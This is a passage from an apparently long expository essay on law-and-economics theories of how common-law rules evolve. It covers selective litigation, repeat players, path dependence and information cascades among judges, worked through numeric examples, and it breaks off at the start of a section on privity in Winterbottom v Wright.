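Suppose a farmer thinks he has a 60% chance of winning and the railway thinks he has a 40% chance. Their joint legal costs are 30. If the crops are worth 100, the farmer expects to win 60 and the railway expects to lose 40. The difference of 20 is less than the legal costs, so they settle. If the crops are worth 200, the difference is 40, which is more than the legal costs, so they go to trial. When two sides are optimistic about their own chances, higher stakes make a settlement harder to reach.

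Priest argued that inefficient rules raise the stakes of disputes. Depoorter and Rubin write in *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process* that such rules impose greater costs on the parties, so there is more to fight over even if neither party has any interest in future cases. In the earlier example, the farmers prevented the fires themselves, and the waste was the expense of their precautions. Suppose instead that bare strips don't work. If the farmers bear the loss, the railway has no reason to fit guards, so there are more fires and they do more damage. This leads to more disputes, and a larger share of them go to trial because the losses are greater.

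A rule can cause many accidents but few trials. Miceli compares a rule that makes injurers pay for every accident with one under which they never pay. Under the second rule, injurers take less care and cause more accidents, but victims settle more readily because they have little chance of winning. Which rule produces more trials depends on whether the rise in accidents outweighs the higher rate of settlement. Priest's conclusion holds only if the inefficient rule produces more trials in total.

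### The rules nobody challenges

Priest was mainly interested in how this affects the whole stock of rules, including those nobody is currently contesting. A rule's challenge rate is the probability that someone contests it in court in a given period. If there are 50 efficient rules with a challenge rate of 20% and 50 inefficient rules with a challenge rate of 40%, the courts hear challenges to 10 efficient rules and 20 inefficient ones in the first period.

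Suppose the judges are indifferent to efficiency, so that half of the 30 cases produce an efficient rule and half an inefficient one. The 40 unchallenged efficient rules remain and the courts add 15 more, so there are now 55 efficient rules and 45 inefficient ones. The efficient share keeps rising in smaller steps and levels off at about two-thirds. It doesn't reach 100% because people also challenge efficient rules, and the judges replace some of them with inefficient ones.

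Priest thought that efficient rules would last longer even under judges who disliked them. In the example, if judges choose the efficient rule in only 40% of the 30 cases, they produce 12 efficient rules, and the total number of efficient rules still rises from 50 to 52. If they choose it in only 30% of the cases, they produce 9, and the total falls to 49. Miceli says that selective litigation improves the law only if judges are not biased against efficiency, and that a sufficiently biased judiciary can make the law worse.

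The two claims can be reconciled. If judges choose the efficient rule 30% of the time, the share of efficient rules eventually levels off at about 46%. That is lower than the share at the start, but well above the 30% in the judges' own decisions. Selection helps in both cases, though with hostile judges it may not help enough to keep the law from getting worse.

The example also shows how much we can infer when nobody challenges a rule. Of the 70 rules left alone in the first period, 40 are efficient, or 57%, compared with 50% of the original stock. One period without a challenge is therefore weak evidence that a rule is efficient. Five in a row are stronger evidence, since about 81% of the original rules that go unchallenged that long are efficient. But these inferences hold only if people challenge inefficient rules more often than efficient ones. If they challenged both at the same rate,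 we could infer nothing about a rule's efficiency even from a century without a lawsuit.

People who study only the cases that reach court will think the law is less efficient than it is. Like judges, they see an unrepresentative sample of rules. In the first period, two-thirds of the challenged rules were inefficient, compared with half of all the rules.

### What both models assume

Neither model needs judges who want efficient rules or can recognise them. They do need several other things to be true:

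- Only decided cases change the law, and parties who can both gain from a settlement reach one.
- Bargaining around a bad rule is expensive enough that the rule causes real waste.
- The people who bear that waste, or others with the same interest, can bring a lawsuit and can afford it.
- Courts replace challenged rules at least some of the time, and they don't lean so strongly toward inefficient rules that they cancel the effect of selection.
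- Somebody proposes a better rule to the court.
- Conditions change slowly enough that a rule which was efficient when the court adopted it remains so for a while.

Rubin's model also requires both parties to be repeat players with stakes typical of their side. Priest's does not, but it requires the parties to disagree about their chances of winning, and to disagree at least as much under bad rules as under good ones. If both sides know that the courts will uphold a terrible rule, they agree about their chances and settle, however high the stakes.

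## 1978 to 2003: the limits of selection by litigants

Rubin and Priest argued that lawsuits push the law toward efficient rules, but neither worked out how far. Cooter and Kornhauser (1980) did so in *Can Litigation Improve the Law without the Help of Judges* by treating legal change as a Markov chain, a series of random moves in which the odds of the next move depend only on the present state. The state in their model is the rule in force, so a rule's age doesn't affect its odds of being overturned.

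### A stock of rules that never comes to rest

Miceli (2010), in *Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules*, reduces the model to two rules. Let x be the share of efficient rules in the whole stock. In each period people challenge a fraction p_E of the efficient rules and a fraction p_I of the inefficient ones, and a court that hears a challenge picks the efficient rule with probability q. The share of efficient rules falls by x × p_E × (1 − q), because courts replace some of them, and rises by (1 − x) × p_I × q, because courts also replace some inefficient ones. It stops changing when the two flows are equal:

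x p_E (1 − q) = (1 − x) p_I q

Solving for x gives the long-run share:

x = p_I q / (p_I q + p_E (1 − q))

If people challenge 20% of inefficient rules and 10% of efficient ones, the long-run share of rules that are efficient is the same as in the earlier example with 40% and 20%. That share is two-thirds if judges are indifferent (q = 0.5) and 46% if they pick the efficient rule only 30% of the time. Doubling both rates only means the law reaches those shares sooner.

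We can write the result as the ratio of efficient rules to inefficient ones, which is (p_I / p_E) × (q / (1 − q)). The effects of selection by litigants and the leanings of judges multiply, so either can make up for the other. But if judges are indifferent, people would have to challenge inefficient rules 19 times as often as efficient ones for 95% of rules to end up efficient.

The share of efficient rules settles, but individual rules keep changing. Suppose 200 of 300 rules are efficient. In each period, people challenge 20 of the efficient rules, and the courts replace 10 of those with inefficient ones. People also challenge 20 of the 100 inefficient rules, and the courts replace 10 of those with efficient ones. The totals stay the same, although 20 rules have changed. An efficient rule lasts 20 periods on average and an inefficient one lasts 10, so the law on any one question is efficient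 about two-thirds of the time.

The law can reach an efficient rule and stay there only if nobody ever challenges efficient rules or judges always choose them. In Rubin's original model, nobody challenges an efficient rule because the parties settle every dispute once it is in place. According to Miceli, Cooter and Kornhauser found more generally that litigation raises the proportion of efficient rules but, except under special conditions, never removes all the inefficient ones.

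Whether selection by litigants raises the number of efficient rules depends on where the law starts. If 240 of the 300 rules are efficient, people challenge 24 of them and the courts replace 12 with inefficient ones, while the 60 inefficient rules yield only 6 new efficient ones. The total drops to 234. The model therefore supports improvement on average only for law that starts with fewer efficient rules than its long-run level.

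### Which rule produces more trials

The formula takes the challenge rates as given. Miceli derived them in a 2008 paper that compared a rule under which injurers always pay with one under which they never pay. He multiplied the accident rate by the share of accidents that end in a trial. In his model, victims know how much they have lost but injurers don't, so an injurer makes the same offer to every victim. Victims with small losses accept it, and those with large losses go to court.

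These figures are invented but fit his model. An accident costs the victim 500 on average, a trial costs the two sides 300 in total, and half the judges favour each rule.

| | Injurers never pay | Injurers always pay |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on precautions per encounter | 0 | 12 |
| Chance of an accident | 10% | 6% |
| Share of accidents that go to trial | 25% | 50% |
| Trials per 1,000 encounters | 25 | 30 |
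| Total cost per encounter | 57.5 | 51 |
| Long-run share of rules | 55% | 45% |

Making injurers pay costs less overall, yet it becomes the less common rule because it produces more trials, which give judges more chances to replace it. Miceli points out that selection does help in one respect, since trials cost money and selection favors rules that produce fewer of them. But selection depends only on the number of trials, so a rule that prevents a great deal of harm can still become less common because it brings more people to court.

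If trial rates are held fixed, the strength of precedent does not affect the mixture of good and bad rules that Miceli's formula predicts. Judges who usually follow precedent are slower to abandon both good and bad rules, so the law moves toward the same mixture more slowly. Miceli (2009), in *Legal Change*, still argues that binding precedent is desirable because it restrains biased judges. His formula assumes that every precedent is equally strong, however many courts have confirmed it.

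### When a failed challenge makes things worse

Landes and Posner (1978), in *Adjudication as a Private Good*, rejected that assumption. In Rubin's model, a successful challenge replaces the bad rule and a failed one changes nothing, so people harmed by the rule can keep trying. Landes and Posner thought that precedents accumulate. One efficient decision is unlikely to override a hundred earlier decisions the other way, and each failed challenge adds another precedent for the inefficient rule.

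This changes who wants to sue. In the railway example, leaving the loss from fires on the farmers wastes 400 over ten years. Suppose the precedents conflict, and each new decision raises or lowers by five percentage points the chance that courts will make the railway pay. Five points are worth 20 to the two sides together. If courts now make the railway pay 70% of the time, a trial has an expected joint gain of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20, or 8, and the parties go to trial if their legal costs are lower than that. If courts make the railway pay only 30% of the time, a trial has an expected joint loss of 8, so the parties settle even if a trial would involve no legal costs.

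Landes and Posner therefore predicted the opposite pattern of lawsuits from Rubin's. When both sides have equal stakes in the future, people litigate the rules that are already fairly good, and these get better. Under a bad rule, farmers go on clearing their strips, and nobody brings a case that might change it. The law still improves on average, but its worst rules stay as they are.

The authors suspected that this result was too extreme, because it depends on both sides agreeing about the odds. Old precedents are hard to interpret, so the longer a rule lies dormant, the more likely the parties are to disagree about whether a court would still follow it, and to go to trial as a result.

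But if disagreement brings a bad rule to court, as in Priest's model, the court may well confirm it. Priest had assumed that judges choose efficient rules at a constant rate, whatever earlier judges did. Landes and Posner objected that this ignores precedent. If courts follow precedent, most challenges to an inefficient rule will fail, and more lawsuits will produce more decisions confirming the rule, each adding to its authority.

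The damage this does depends on how closely courts follow the majority of past decisions. Say seven decisions support the bad rule and three oppose it. If courts follow the majority 80% of the time, ten more cases will typically bring the count to 15 against 5, raising the bad rule's share from 70% to 75%. If they follow it 70% of the time, the count typically becomes 14 against 6 and the share stays at 70%. Even then the rule is harder to displace, because a single contrary decision now changes the share only about half as much. In 1983 another economist, Parsons, combined this argument with Priest's and concluded that the common law tends to become "reckless", favouring rules that lead to too many accidents.

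Posner had strong reason to want the selection argument to succeed, since it would have supplied the mechanism missing from his claim about the efficiency of the common law. But he and Landes concluded that its supporters had overstated it. They called this disappointing because they still believed that many judge-made rules were efficient and could no longer explain how they had become so.

### One railway and fifty farmers

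If the farmers act together, as assumed so far, they have a further advantage, which the economist John Goodman described in 1978. The side with more at stake will spend more on lawyers and evidence, and so is more likely to win. Over ten years the farmers would gain 1,000 from the efficient rule and the railway would lose 600. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, the two sides will spend in proportion to their stakes, and the farmers will win the efficient rule 62.5% of the time, even if the judges have no view about efficiency.

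If the same land belonged to fifty farmers who couldn't agree to share the cost of a lawsuit, each would have a stake of 20 against the railway's 600, and his chance of winning would fall to about 3%, although the waste would be the same. In Goodman's contest, the litigant with the larger stake is more likely to win, even if that stake is much smaller than the total stake of everyone affected.

The legal scholar Marc Galanter had already argued in 1974 that repeat players tend to win in court. Drawing on his work, Rubin notes that they can bring the same issue back until they win, outspend their opponents, or wait for a case with especially favourable facts.

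Even without these methods, the railway gains from choosing which cases to settle. Suppose each of the fifty farmers expects to be in court at most once. Occasionally a fire destroys crops worth 200, and the farmer wants his money but doesn't care about the rule. A trial costs each side 50, and the judge decides by tossing a coin. If the toss goes against the present rule, the new rule lasts for ten years.

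| | Farmers bear the loss | Railway bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a trial to the farmer | 50 | 50 |
| Railway's expected payment for the crops | 100 | 100 |
| Railway's legal costs | 50 | 50 |
| Expected effect on the railway of a change of rule | Loss of 300 | Gain of 300 |
| Most the railway would pay to avoid a trial | 450 | Nothing; it expects to gain 150 |
| Result | Settlement | Trial |

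When the farmers joined together, they fought the inefficient rule and paid to protect the efficient one. With fifty separate farmers, the opposite happens. Under the efficient rule, the railway refuses to pay and lets the farmer sue, because each trial gives it an even chance of winning a rule worth 600. Once it has won, it pays off anyone who might challenge the new rule. Paying off three farmers in ten years would cost it a little over 150, far less than the guards would. The tactic would fail only if about a dozen farmers demanded money over the same period.

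If the railway bought off every challenger, the efficient rule would eventually disappear for good. In practice a few farmers would refuse its offers. Suppose people challenge the inefficient rule in only 5% of periods and the efficient one in 20%. Suppose also that judges would pick the efficient rule half the time if both sides spent the same amount, but the railway's heavier spending cuts the farmers' chance of winning to 30%. The long-run formula gives the efficient rule a share of about 10%.

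The railway cannot always do this. Landes and Posner considered accidents at railway crossings, assuming that the railway could prevent them more cheaply than the people it injured, so that the efficient rule would make the railway liable. If the precedents against the railway are strong, no reasonable amount of spending will give it a good chance of winning, so it settles and the efficient rule survives. If they are weak, it can spend enough to win and then use its wins as precedents in later cases. Whether the efficient rule survives can therefore depend on how strong the precedents were at the start.

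They drew from this the testable prediction that the law on crossing accidents should be less efficient than the law on collisions between ships, where both sides are usually shipowners. They were equally suspicious of law made by public agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices American business practices, may do best to "pick on" small firms that have little reason to fight for a good precedent.

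One-time litigants do have some ways to catch up. A trade association can pay for a test case, many small claimants can join in a class action, and outsiders can file briefs in other people's cases. The economist Jack Hirshleifer concluded in 1982 that the law comes to favour whichever side can more easily organise and raise money for lawsuits, whether or not that side's rule is efficient. If the farmers can form an association but people injured at railway crossings can't, litigation will improve the rules on crops but not those on crossings.

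Lawyers are already organised in this sense. A farmer may be in court once in his life, but his lawyer will have a similar client next year and so has a lasting interest in the rule. That interest may not correct for the railway's advantage, because a lawyer who earns a share of what his clients win does best under rules that produce many large claims. He earns nothing if the railway fits guards and no crops burn.

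Rubin and Martin Bailey argued in 1994 that plaintiffs' lawyers had shaped modern American tort law through this kind of pressure. Rubin wrote in a later survey that he and Bailey had shown this. Their argument explains how the law could move against large companies, which the railway example cannot. But lawyers who defend companies also have a lasting interest in the rules and get paid when people sue, so the theory has to explain why the plaintiffs' side prevailed.

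### What judges can see

Judges may not be able to correct for these problems. Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that even judges who want efficient rules can't reliably find them, because they see only the disputes that existing rules generate.

A version of the barge example shows how this could mislead a careful judge. A hundred owners each face an expected loss of 100, which a watchman would cut to 20. A watchman costs 50 for eighty of them and 150 for the other twenty, who moor in remote places. The courts require every owner to have a watchman and make those without one pay for their accidents. The eighty obey, and the twenty find it cheaper to pay. Every owner who loses in court is therefore someone for whom a watchman costs more than he saves.

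If the judge concludes from these cases that the requirement is wasteful and abolishes it, the eighty dismiss their watchmen too, and the total cost for all hundred owners rises from 7,600 to 10,000. The judge could have excused only the remote owners, but he would have had to know that they were unusual. The owners who could tell him so have obeyed the rule and have no reason to be in court.

Rubin and Priest had relied on bad rules being overrepresented in court, which can improve the law even when judges don't care about efficiency. Hadfield points out that courts also see an unrepresentative sample of the people living under each rule, which can mislead judges who do care about efficiency. Economists could partly correct this error by studying owners who never get sued, but the parties would have to find that evidence and bring it to court.

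Selection also makes it hard for historians to work out why the law changed. In the nineteenth century, American courts replaced strict liability with negligence for most accidents between strangers. The historian Morton Horwitz argued in 1977 that judges did this deliberately to subsidise industry. The railways' advantage as repeat players could have produced the same change in the law.

In *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution*, Hylton (2005) offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on anyone favouring the railways. An injured person often can't tell whether the railway was careless, but the railway usually knows, so it settles when it was careless and fights when it wasn't. Out of 100 claims, half of them good, the railway might settle the 50 good ones and take the other 50 to judgment. If the courts get one in ten of these wrong, the railway wins 45 and loses 5. The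 published decisions then run nine to one in its favour, and most of them give reasons why railways are not liable.

On Hylton's account this may even improve the law, because the decisions come to reflect the railway's private knowledge about safe practice, much as Hayek hoped. A long run of victories for one side is therefore poor evidence that it has captured the courts. It is equally poor evidence that the resulting rules are good, since the decisions don't reflect what the railway knew about the cases it settled.

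Miceli accepts that judges may have introduced negligence to help industry but doubts that this explains why it has lasted. Judges no longer have any reason to subsidise railways, and later changes in the law, such as those on defective products, have favoured victims. He suggests that negligence survives in most of accident law because it is efficient and litigants therefore challenge it less often. This is possible, but Landes and Posner's argument fits the same facts. After a century of decisions applying negligence, a challenger would expect to lose whether or not the rule was efficient.

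### Where the law might still improve

Rubin accepted much of this criticism in 1982. His case no longer depended on the whole common law being efficient, and he argued that the models were useful because they predicted which parts would be.

He thought the rule hardly mattered where people have contracts with one another. A landlord and tenant who dislike it can write a different term into the lease, as long as the courts will enforce it. Landes and Posner agreed that when people can contract around a bad rule, the harm it does is limited to the cost of avoiding it.

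Rubin expected efficient rules where people have no contract but both sides have similar lasting interests. Car accidents were his main example. A driver expects few accidents, but his insurer deals with thousands. The insurer is as likely to cover the victim as the driver at fault, so it has an interest in the rule with the lowest total cost. Some American states had replaced most lawsuits over car accidents with "no-fault" insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays. The economist Elisabeth Landes found that accidents rose significantly as a result. Rubin admitted that this showed only that one alternative was probably worse than the common law.

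His other example was false advertising. The common law gave a company almost no remedy when a competitor lied about its products, unless the competitor passed off its own goods as the company's. Congress provided a wider remedy in the Lanham Act. Rubin and Ellen Jordan examined all the false advertising cases that companies had brought under the act and found that it had made virtually no difference. Perhaps few of the lies that the old rule left without a remedy were worth suing over, or perhaps judges used to the old rule read the new one narrowly.

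When the two sides have no contract with each other, Rubin expected the law to favour the side with more at stake in future cases. In early nineteenth-century England, disputes over smoke and smells were mostly between neighbouring landowners, and a victim could easily get a court to stop the nuisance. By the end of the century the polluter was usually a factory and the victim a private person, as in the example of the railway and the fifty farmers, and the law had shifted in the factory's favour. But we can't be sure that the new rules were inefficient, because people may have been willing to put up with smoke in return for industry.

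Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying, objected that if spending on lawsuits makes the common law efficient, spending on lobbying should make statutes efficient too, and most economists of law thought that statutes were not. Rubin replied that both kinds of spending produce good law only when the people who spend represent everyone affected. In his view, nineteenth-century interest groups were expensive to organise, so individuals brought most of the lawsuits and did most of the lobbying. Cities, telephones and television later made groups cheaper to form, and both kinds of law came to serve those groups.

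This explains a lot with one cause, but Rubin had little evidence about the courts. He pointed out that outside groups had filed briefs in four of six cases on unfair contract terms, but six cases can't show that such groups changed the common law. The farmers' problem was also that they were too hard to organise, so easier organising should sometimes help. Rubin himself thought that environmental laws were wasteful but had probably done more good than harm. In his 1998 survey, he wrote that the models had "not succeeded in the original task" of explaining why the common law was efficient, though they had helped to show when it might be.

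Zywicki thought that Rubin and Priest had described only half of the market for law. They explained what litigants demand, but not why judges used to supply efficient rules and later stopped. He measures a group's demand for a favourable rule as

D = V × L

where V is what the rule is worth to the group each year and L is the number of years it will last. A rule worth $1 million a year is a far better investment if it lasts for twenty years than if it lasts for one.

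Zywicki argues that the older common law discouraged such investments. Judges felt freer to depart from earlier decisions, so a group that won a favourable rule might not keep it for long. Respect for contracts and custom let people avoid rules that would have transferred money from them. Several English courts also competed for the same cases, and their revenue depended partly on fees, so a court with wasteful rules could lose business to another. As precedent became more binding and courts stopped competing, he says, groups had more to gain from winning a favourable rule. This partly answers Christainsen's complaint that judges never lose customers, since English judges did lose them when courts competed.

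Competition of this kind works best when both sides choose the court. Landes and Posner note that English judges received part of their pay from litigants' fees until 1825, and that the common law courts gradually took over business from the merchants' own courts, absorbing many of their rules. The courts couldn't win this business just by favouring plaintiffs, because merchants would stop dealing with anyone who used a biased court. That check is missing after an accident between strangers. If the plaintiff chooses the court, courts that want fees have a reason to favour plaintiffs, but requiring both sides to agree can be just as bad. In Landes and Posner's example of damage from sonic booms, an aircraft owner would never accept a judge known for making aircraft owners pay.

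They also saw advantages in ending the competition. People can't plan around a rule if each court has its own, and a judge who gets paid by the case may write confusing opinions that lead to more cases. Zywicki assumes for the sake of argument that the common law was once efficient and then declined, and asks what could have caused this.

Rubin's model also raises a problem for his case for weak precedent. In that model, people challenge bad rules because they expect a better one to last. If a new rule lasts five years instead of ten, the railway has less to gain from capturing it, but the farmers as a group also have less to gain from overturning a bad rule, because the waste they could end falls from 400 to 200. At even odds, they would then sue only if the joint legal costs were below 100, rather than 200, so some bad rules they would once have challenged would survive.

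## 1985 to 2018: path dependence and doctrines that outlast their reasons

In Cooter and Kornhauser's model, a stock of rules eventually reaches the same mixture of good and bad whether the rules were all efficient or all inefficient at first. Landes and Posner had already given a reason to doubt this, since each decision confirming a bad rule can make the next challenge harder. In the 1980s economists who studied technology worked out a general theory of path dependence, and legal scholars later applied it to precedent. Puffert notes in *Path Dependence* that choices people make under temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions change.

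The economist Paul David introduced the best-known example of path dependence in 1985. The QWERTY keyboard dates from the 1870s, and in the 1930s August Dvorak offered a layout that David considered far better. David repeated a claim that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of finishing it. Hardly anyone switched, because few offices had Dvorak machines for typists to learn on, and few offices bought them because few typists could use them.

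Brian Arthur, another economist, showed in 1989 how such a situation could arise by chance. In a simplified version of his model, half the buyers prefer machine A by 10 points and the other half prefer machine B by 10 points, but each machine also gains a point for every person who has already bought it. Buyers arrive in random order. Once A leads by more than 10 sales, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and B never sells again.

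### An urn full of precedents

A simple model of the same process in courts is an urn that starts with one ball for rule A and one for rule B. Each court with a new case draws a ball at random, follows that rule, and puts the ball back with another for the same rule. If the first two courts both draw A, the urn then holds three balls for A and one for B, so the third court has a 75% chance of following A.

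After many cases, A's share of the balls settles at some fixed level. Before the first draw, every level from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After two draws for A, the chance that its share settles below x is x³, so the chance that A keeps a long-run majority is

1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8

A's advantage came from the two early draws, not from its merits. If the urn had started with 50 balls for each rule, the same two draws would have given A only about a 58% chance of a long-run majority. Two decisions can therefore matter far more on a new question than on an old one.

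If ten states each had their own urn, each state's law would settle, but at a different level. Nothing in the urn process would tend to improve the law.

Real courts sometimes look at the merits. Suppose B is the better rule, and one court in ten ignores the urn and correctly chooses B. B's share then climbs toward 100% however the first cases went. But if A won the first two, A's expected share takes roughly 250 more decisions to fall to half. Even a little independent judgment can turn permanent lock-in into a delay. If the question reaches an appeal court twice in a decade, though, that delay would last more than a thousand years.

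### When a bad path counts as a failure

An old choice can persist without being a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm, as when a man parts his hair on the left all his life because he once happened to do so. In the second, people regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew, but changing it would now cost too much. Only the third is inefficient in their sense. It requires a feasible way to recognise and reach a better outcome, with benefits that exceed all the costs, including administration.

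The barge example shows how the test works. The courts required a watchman, for a total cost of 80 per barge each year, although a second mooring line would have reduced the total to 55. Changing the rule would save 25 per barge each year, or 250 over ten years. If lawsuits and disrupted contracts would cost 300 per barge, the courts should keep the rule, even if they regret having adopted it. If the change would cost only 100, keeping the watchman rule is a real failure.

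Liebowitz and Margolis argue that David began with plausible claims about harmless persistence, which made his much stronger claim about waste easier to accept. They class Arthur's kind of lock-in as third-degree, provided that the people choosing could find out what each option would yield. They find no good evidence that private markets produce remediable lock-in, since people there can profit by getting others out of a bad choice. A company with a better keyboard could train typists at its own expense and recover the money from sales. They are less confident about other institutions and accept that precedent puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the law to become efficient. A litigant who gets rid of a bad rule can't charge the others who benefit.

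Their standard is the right one for deciding whether to change a rule, but it is easy to misuse. If we infer from a rule's survival that it must have been too expensive to change, no rule could ever fail the test. Places with similar conditions that did change the rule provide better evidence, since they show that a change was feasible and roughly what it cost.

### Hathaway's three kinds

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway argued in *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001) that a system of precedent is path dependent by design and that three theories of path dependence apply to it.

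The first, increasing returns, comes from economics and resembles the urn. Each decision makes the next more likely to take the same form. This predicts that early cases have an outsized effect and that change gets harder with time, as lawyers write contracts around a rule and judges build other rules on it.

Hathaway took the idea of evolutionary path dependence from biology. Legal rules stay stable for long periods and then change in bursts, but each change has to start from the existing rules. Natural selection favours the fittest of the existing animals, which may be much less fit than the fittest possible ones. Courts likewise tend to make new rules out of old exceptions, even if someone starting from scratch would choose different ones.

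The third kind, sequencing path dependence, comes from the theory of voting. Suppose three judges must choose between negligence, strict liability and no liability. One ranks them in that order. Another prefers strict liability, then no liability, then negligence. The last prefers no liability, then negligence, then strict liability. A majority favours negligence over strict liability, strict liability over no liability, and no liability over negligence. If each case offers a choice between two rules, and precedent prevents the court from returning to a rule it has rejected, the final rule depends on which choice comes first:

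| First case | Winner | Rival in the second case | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence or strict liability | Negligence | No liability | No liability |
| Strict liability or no liability | Strict liability | Negligence | Negligence |
| No liability or negligence | No liability | Strict liability | Strict liability |

Without precedent, these judges could keep switching between rules forever. Precedent settles the rule, but makes the result depend on the order of the cases. A repeat player who can decide which case to litigate first may be able to choose the final rule without changing any judge's mind.

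Hathaway concluded that, other things being equal, courts should consider relaxing precedent where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. This fits a distinction American judges already draw. The Supreme Court is more willing to overrule its constitutional decisions than its readings of ordinary statutes, because Congress can correct a bad reading by passing a new statute.

Loosening precedent has drawbacks too, since people rely on settled rules. Sourgens (2016), in *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, regards reliance as an inadequate defence of precedent, because people may rely on deeply unjust rules. He instead defends precedent because law built on it stays open to new facts and gradually extends its protection to people it once excluded, in steps that last. Some areas of law have developed this way. But openness to new facts helps only if judges notice them. Gillette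 (2000), in *The Path Dependence of the Law*, points out that precedent may make judges less likely to notice, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case can apply the old rule without justifying it.

### How weak claims can shrink a remedy

Past decisions also influence which cases people bring. Fon, Parisi and Depoorter (2005), in *Litigation, Judicial Path-Dependence, and Legal Change*, studied this in systems such as those of Louisiana and Germany, where a single decision doesn't bind later courts but a consistent line of decisions carries authority. A plaintiff in their model sues only if

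pW − (1 − p)L − C > 0

where p is the chance of winning, W is the award, L is what the plaintiff loses if the case fails (such as a penalty, or worse prospects in later cases) and C is the cost of suing. If more than half of past claims of a certain kind succeeded, courts gradually widen the remedy. If fewer than half did, they narrow it.

Suppose the award is 300, a defeat costs the plaintiff 100, and suing is free. Anyone with more than a 25% chance of winning will sue. If possible claims are spread evenly between a 0% and a 70% chance of success, the claims that reach court succeed 47.5% of the time on average, and the remedy starts to shrink. If suing costs 60, only people with more than a 40% chance will sue, the average success rate is 55%, and the remedy grows.

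Each change in the law then affects the next group of claims. If the narrower remedy cuts the top chance of success from 70% to 60%, the claims that people still bring for free win only 42.5% of the time, and the remedy narrows again. A generous award can therefore narrow the remedy that provides it, because it attracts weak claims whose defeats become precedents against stronger ones.

The selective litigation argument depended on bad rules causing more or larger lawsuits. In Fon and colleagues' model, a remedy grows or shrinks depending on the stakes and costs of suing, and one that prevents a lot of harm can shrink as easily as a useless one. But the model leaves out much of what lawyers do. For example, a lawyer may refuse a weak case that the current client would gain from bringing, because he knows a defeat will hurt his future clients.

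### Judges who copy one another

Courts may repeat an early mistake even when no precedent binds them. If a judge sees that two respected courts have ruled one way, she has some reason to think they were right. If she follows them against her own view, later judges may count her ruling as further evidence, although it adds no new information. Economists call this an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a medical example in which patients refuse good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

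In the standard model, one of two rules is right. Each judge forms a private view, which has a 70% chance of being correct and is independent of the others' views. The judges rule in turn, and each can see the earlier rulings but not the reasoning behind them. The process goes like this:

1. The first judge follows her own view, so everyone can tell what it was.
2. If the second judge's view agrees with that ruling, he follows it. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced, and he tosses a coin.
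3. If the first two rulings agree, the third judge follows them whatever she thinks. The first ruling cancels out her contrary view, and the second probably reflects a view that agreed with the first.
4. The fourth judge learns nothing from the third ruling, so he is in the same position as the third judge and does the same. So does everyone after him.

If the first two rulings conflict, they cancel out and the third judge starts afresh. The first two judges both choose the right rule 59.5% of the time and both choose the wrong one 19.5% of the time. They disagree in the remaining 21% of cases. The share of lines of decisions that eventually settle on the wrong rule is therefore

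0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 25%

This is only slightly better than a single judge, who is wrong 30% of the time, and adding judges at the end of the line doesn't help. Other ways of reaching a decision do much better with judges of the same quality:

| How the judges reach a rule | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The first ruling binds everyone | 30% |
| Each judge sees earlier rulings, and a coin breaks ties | 25% |
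| A majority of three judges who decide independently | 22% |
| Each judge sees earlier rulings, and a tied judge follows his own view | 16% |
| A majority of eleven judges who decide independently | 8% |

Three judges who never read one another's decisions do better than an endless series of judges who read the earlier ones, if judges break ties by flipping a coin. Cardozo's argument from many judges has the same problem, because many decisions are good evidence only if many people have thought about the question for themselves.

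The comparison leaves out one advantage of binding precedent. The first court may work harder on a case if it knows later courts will have to follow its ruling. If the extra effort raised its accuracy from 70% to 85%, a binding first ruling would be wrong 15% of the time instead of 30%.

Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and colleagues stress. However long the line of decisions is, it rests on the views of about two judges, so a modest amount of new public evidence can break the cascade.

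### What appeals and written reasons change

American federal appeals courts are a natural place to look for cascades because a ruling by one circuit (a regional appeals court) doesn't bind the others, but they often read it. In *Stampede to Judgment*, Daughety and Reinganum (1999) modelled appeals courts that try to work out how a supreme court would interpret the law, using private information and one another's decisions. In the model, later courts rely more and more on earlier decisions, and all of the courts may end up wrong. In the paper's real-world example, six circuits had upheld a basic provision of a law before the Supreme Court struck it down.

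If six courts were each right 70% of the time and decided independently, all six would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. In the cascade model with coin-toss ties, all six would be wrong 19.5% of the time. The fact that all six were wrong is therefore some evidence that they weren't independent, but it doesn't show that they copied one another, since they may have made the same mistake because they had learned the same law from the same books. "Wrong" here means only that the Supreme Court disagreed.

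The Supreme Court can break a cascade, but it seldom reviews a question on which the lower courts agree. If it heard a case only when the first two courts conflicted, and always got the answer right, the share of lines that end up wrong would fall only from about 25% to 19.5%, because it would never see the lines in which the first two courts made the same mistake. Losing parties can make this worse by not appealing. In the model in *Careerist Judges*, a loser appeals only if she thinks the higher court is likely to reverse, and six rulings against her side will discourage most people.

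Written opinions can help earlier in the process. In *Precedential Cascades* (1999), the legal scholar Eric Talley examined the analogy between precedents and market prices, which early law and economics scholars had adopted and later ones doubted. He argued that courts will rarely meet the conditions for a cascade. In a written opinion, a judge can say that she found the question close, that she is merely following another court, or that nobody presented evidence on some point. If every judge candidly stated her own view and later judges gave each view its proper weight, the line of cases would almost certainly reach the right rule eventually.

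This depends on how people write and read opinions. Judges usually write to justify a result, which can make a close case look easy. A busy court may note that six circuits agree without checking how many of them thought about the problem. Even if each judge could learn the private view of the judge just before her, some lines of decisions would still settle permanently on the wrong rule. Written reasons make cascades less likely and easier to detect, but later judges still have to be willing to say that many agreeing decisions rest on very little independent judgment.

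### Privity: a rule that judges dismantled

A man named Wright promised the Postmaster General that he would keep a mail coach in good repair. The coach broke down because of a hidden defect, and its driver, Winterbottom, was lamed for life. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), an English court rejected the driver's claim because he had no contract with Wright. Lawyers call the relationship between the parties to a contract privity. One judge feared that if the driver could sue, every passenger and passer-by could too.

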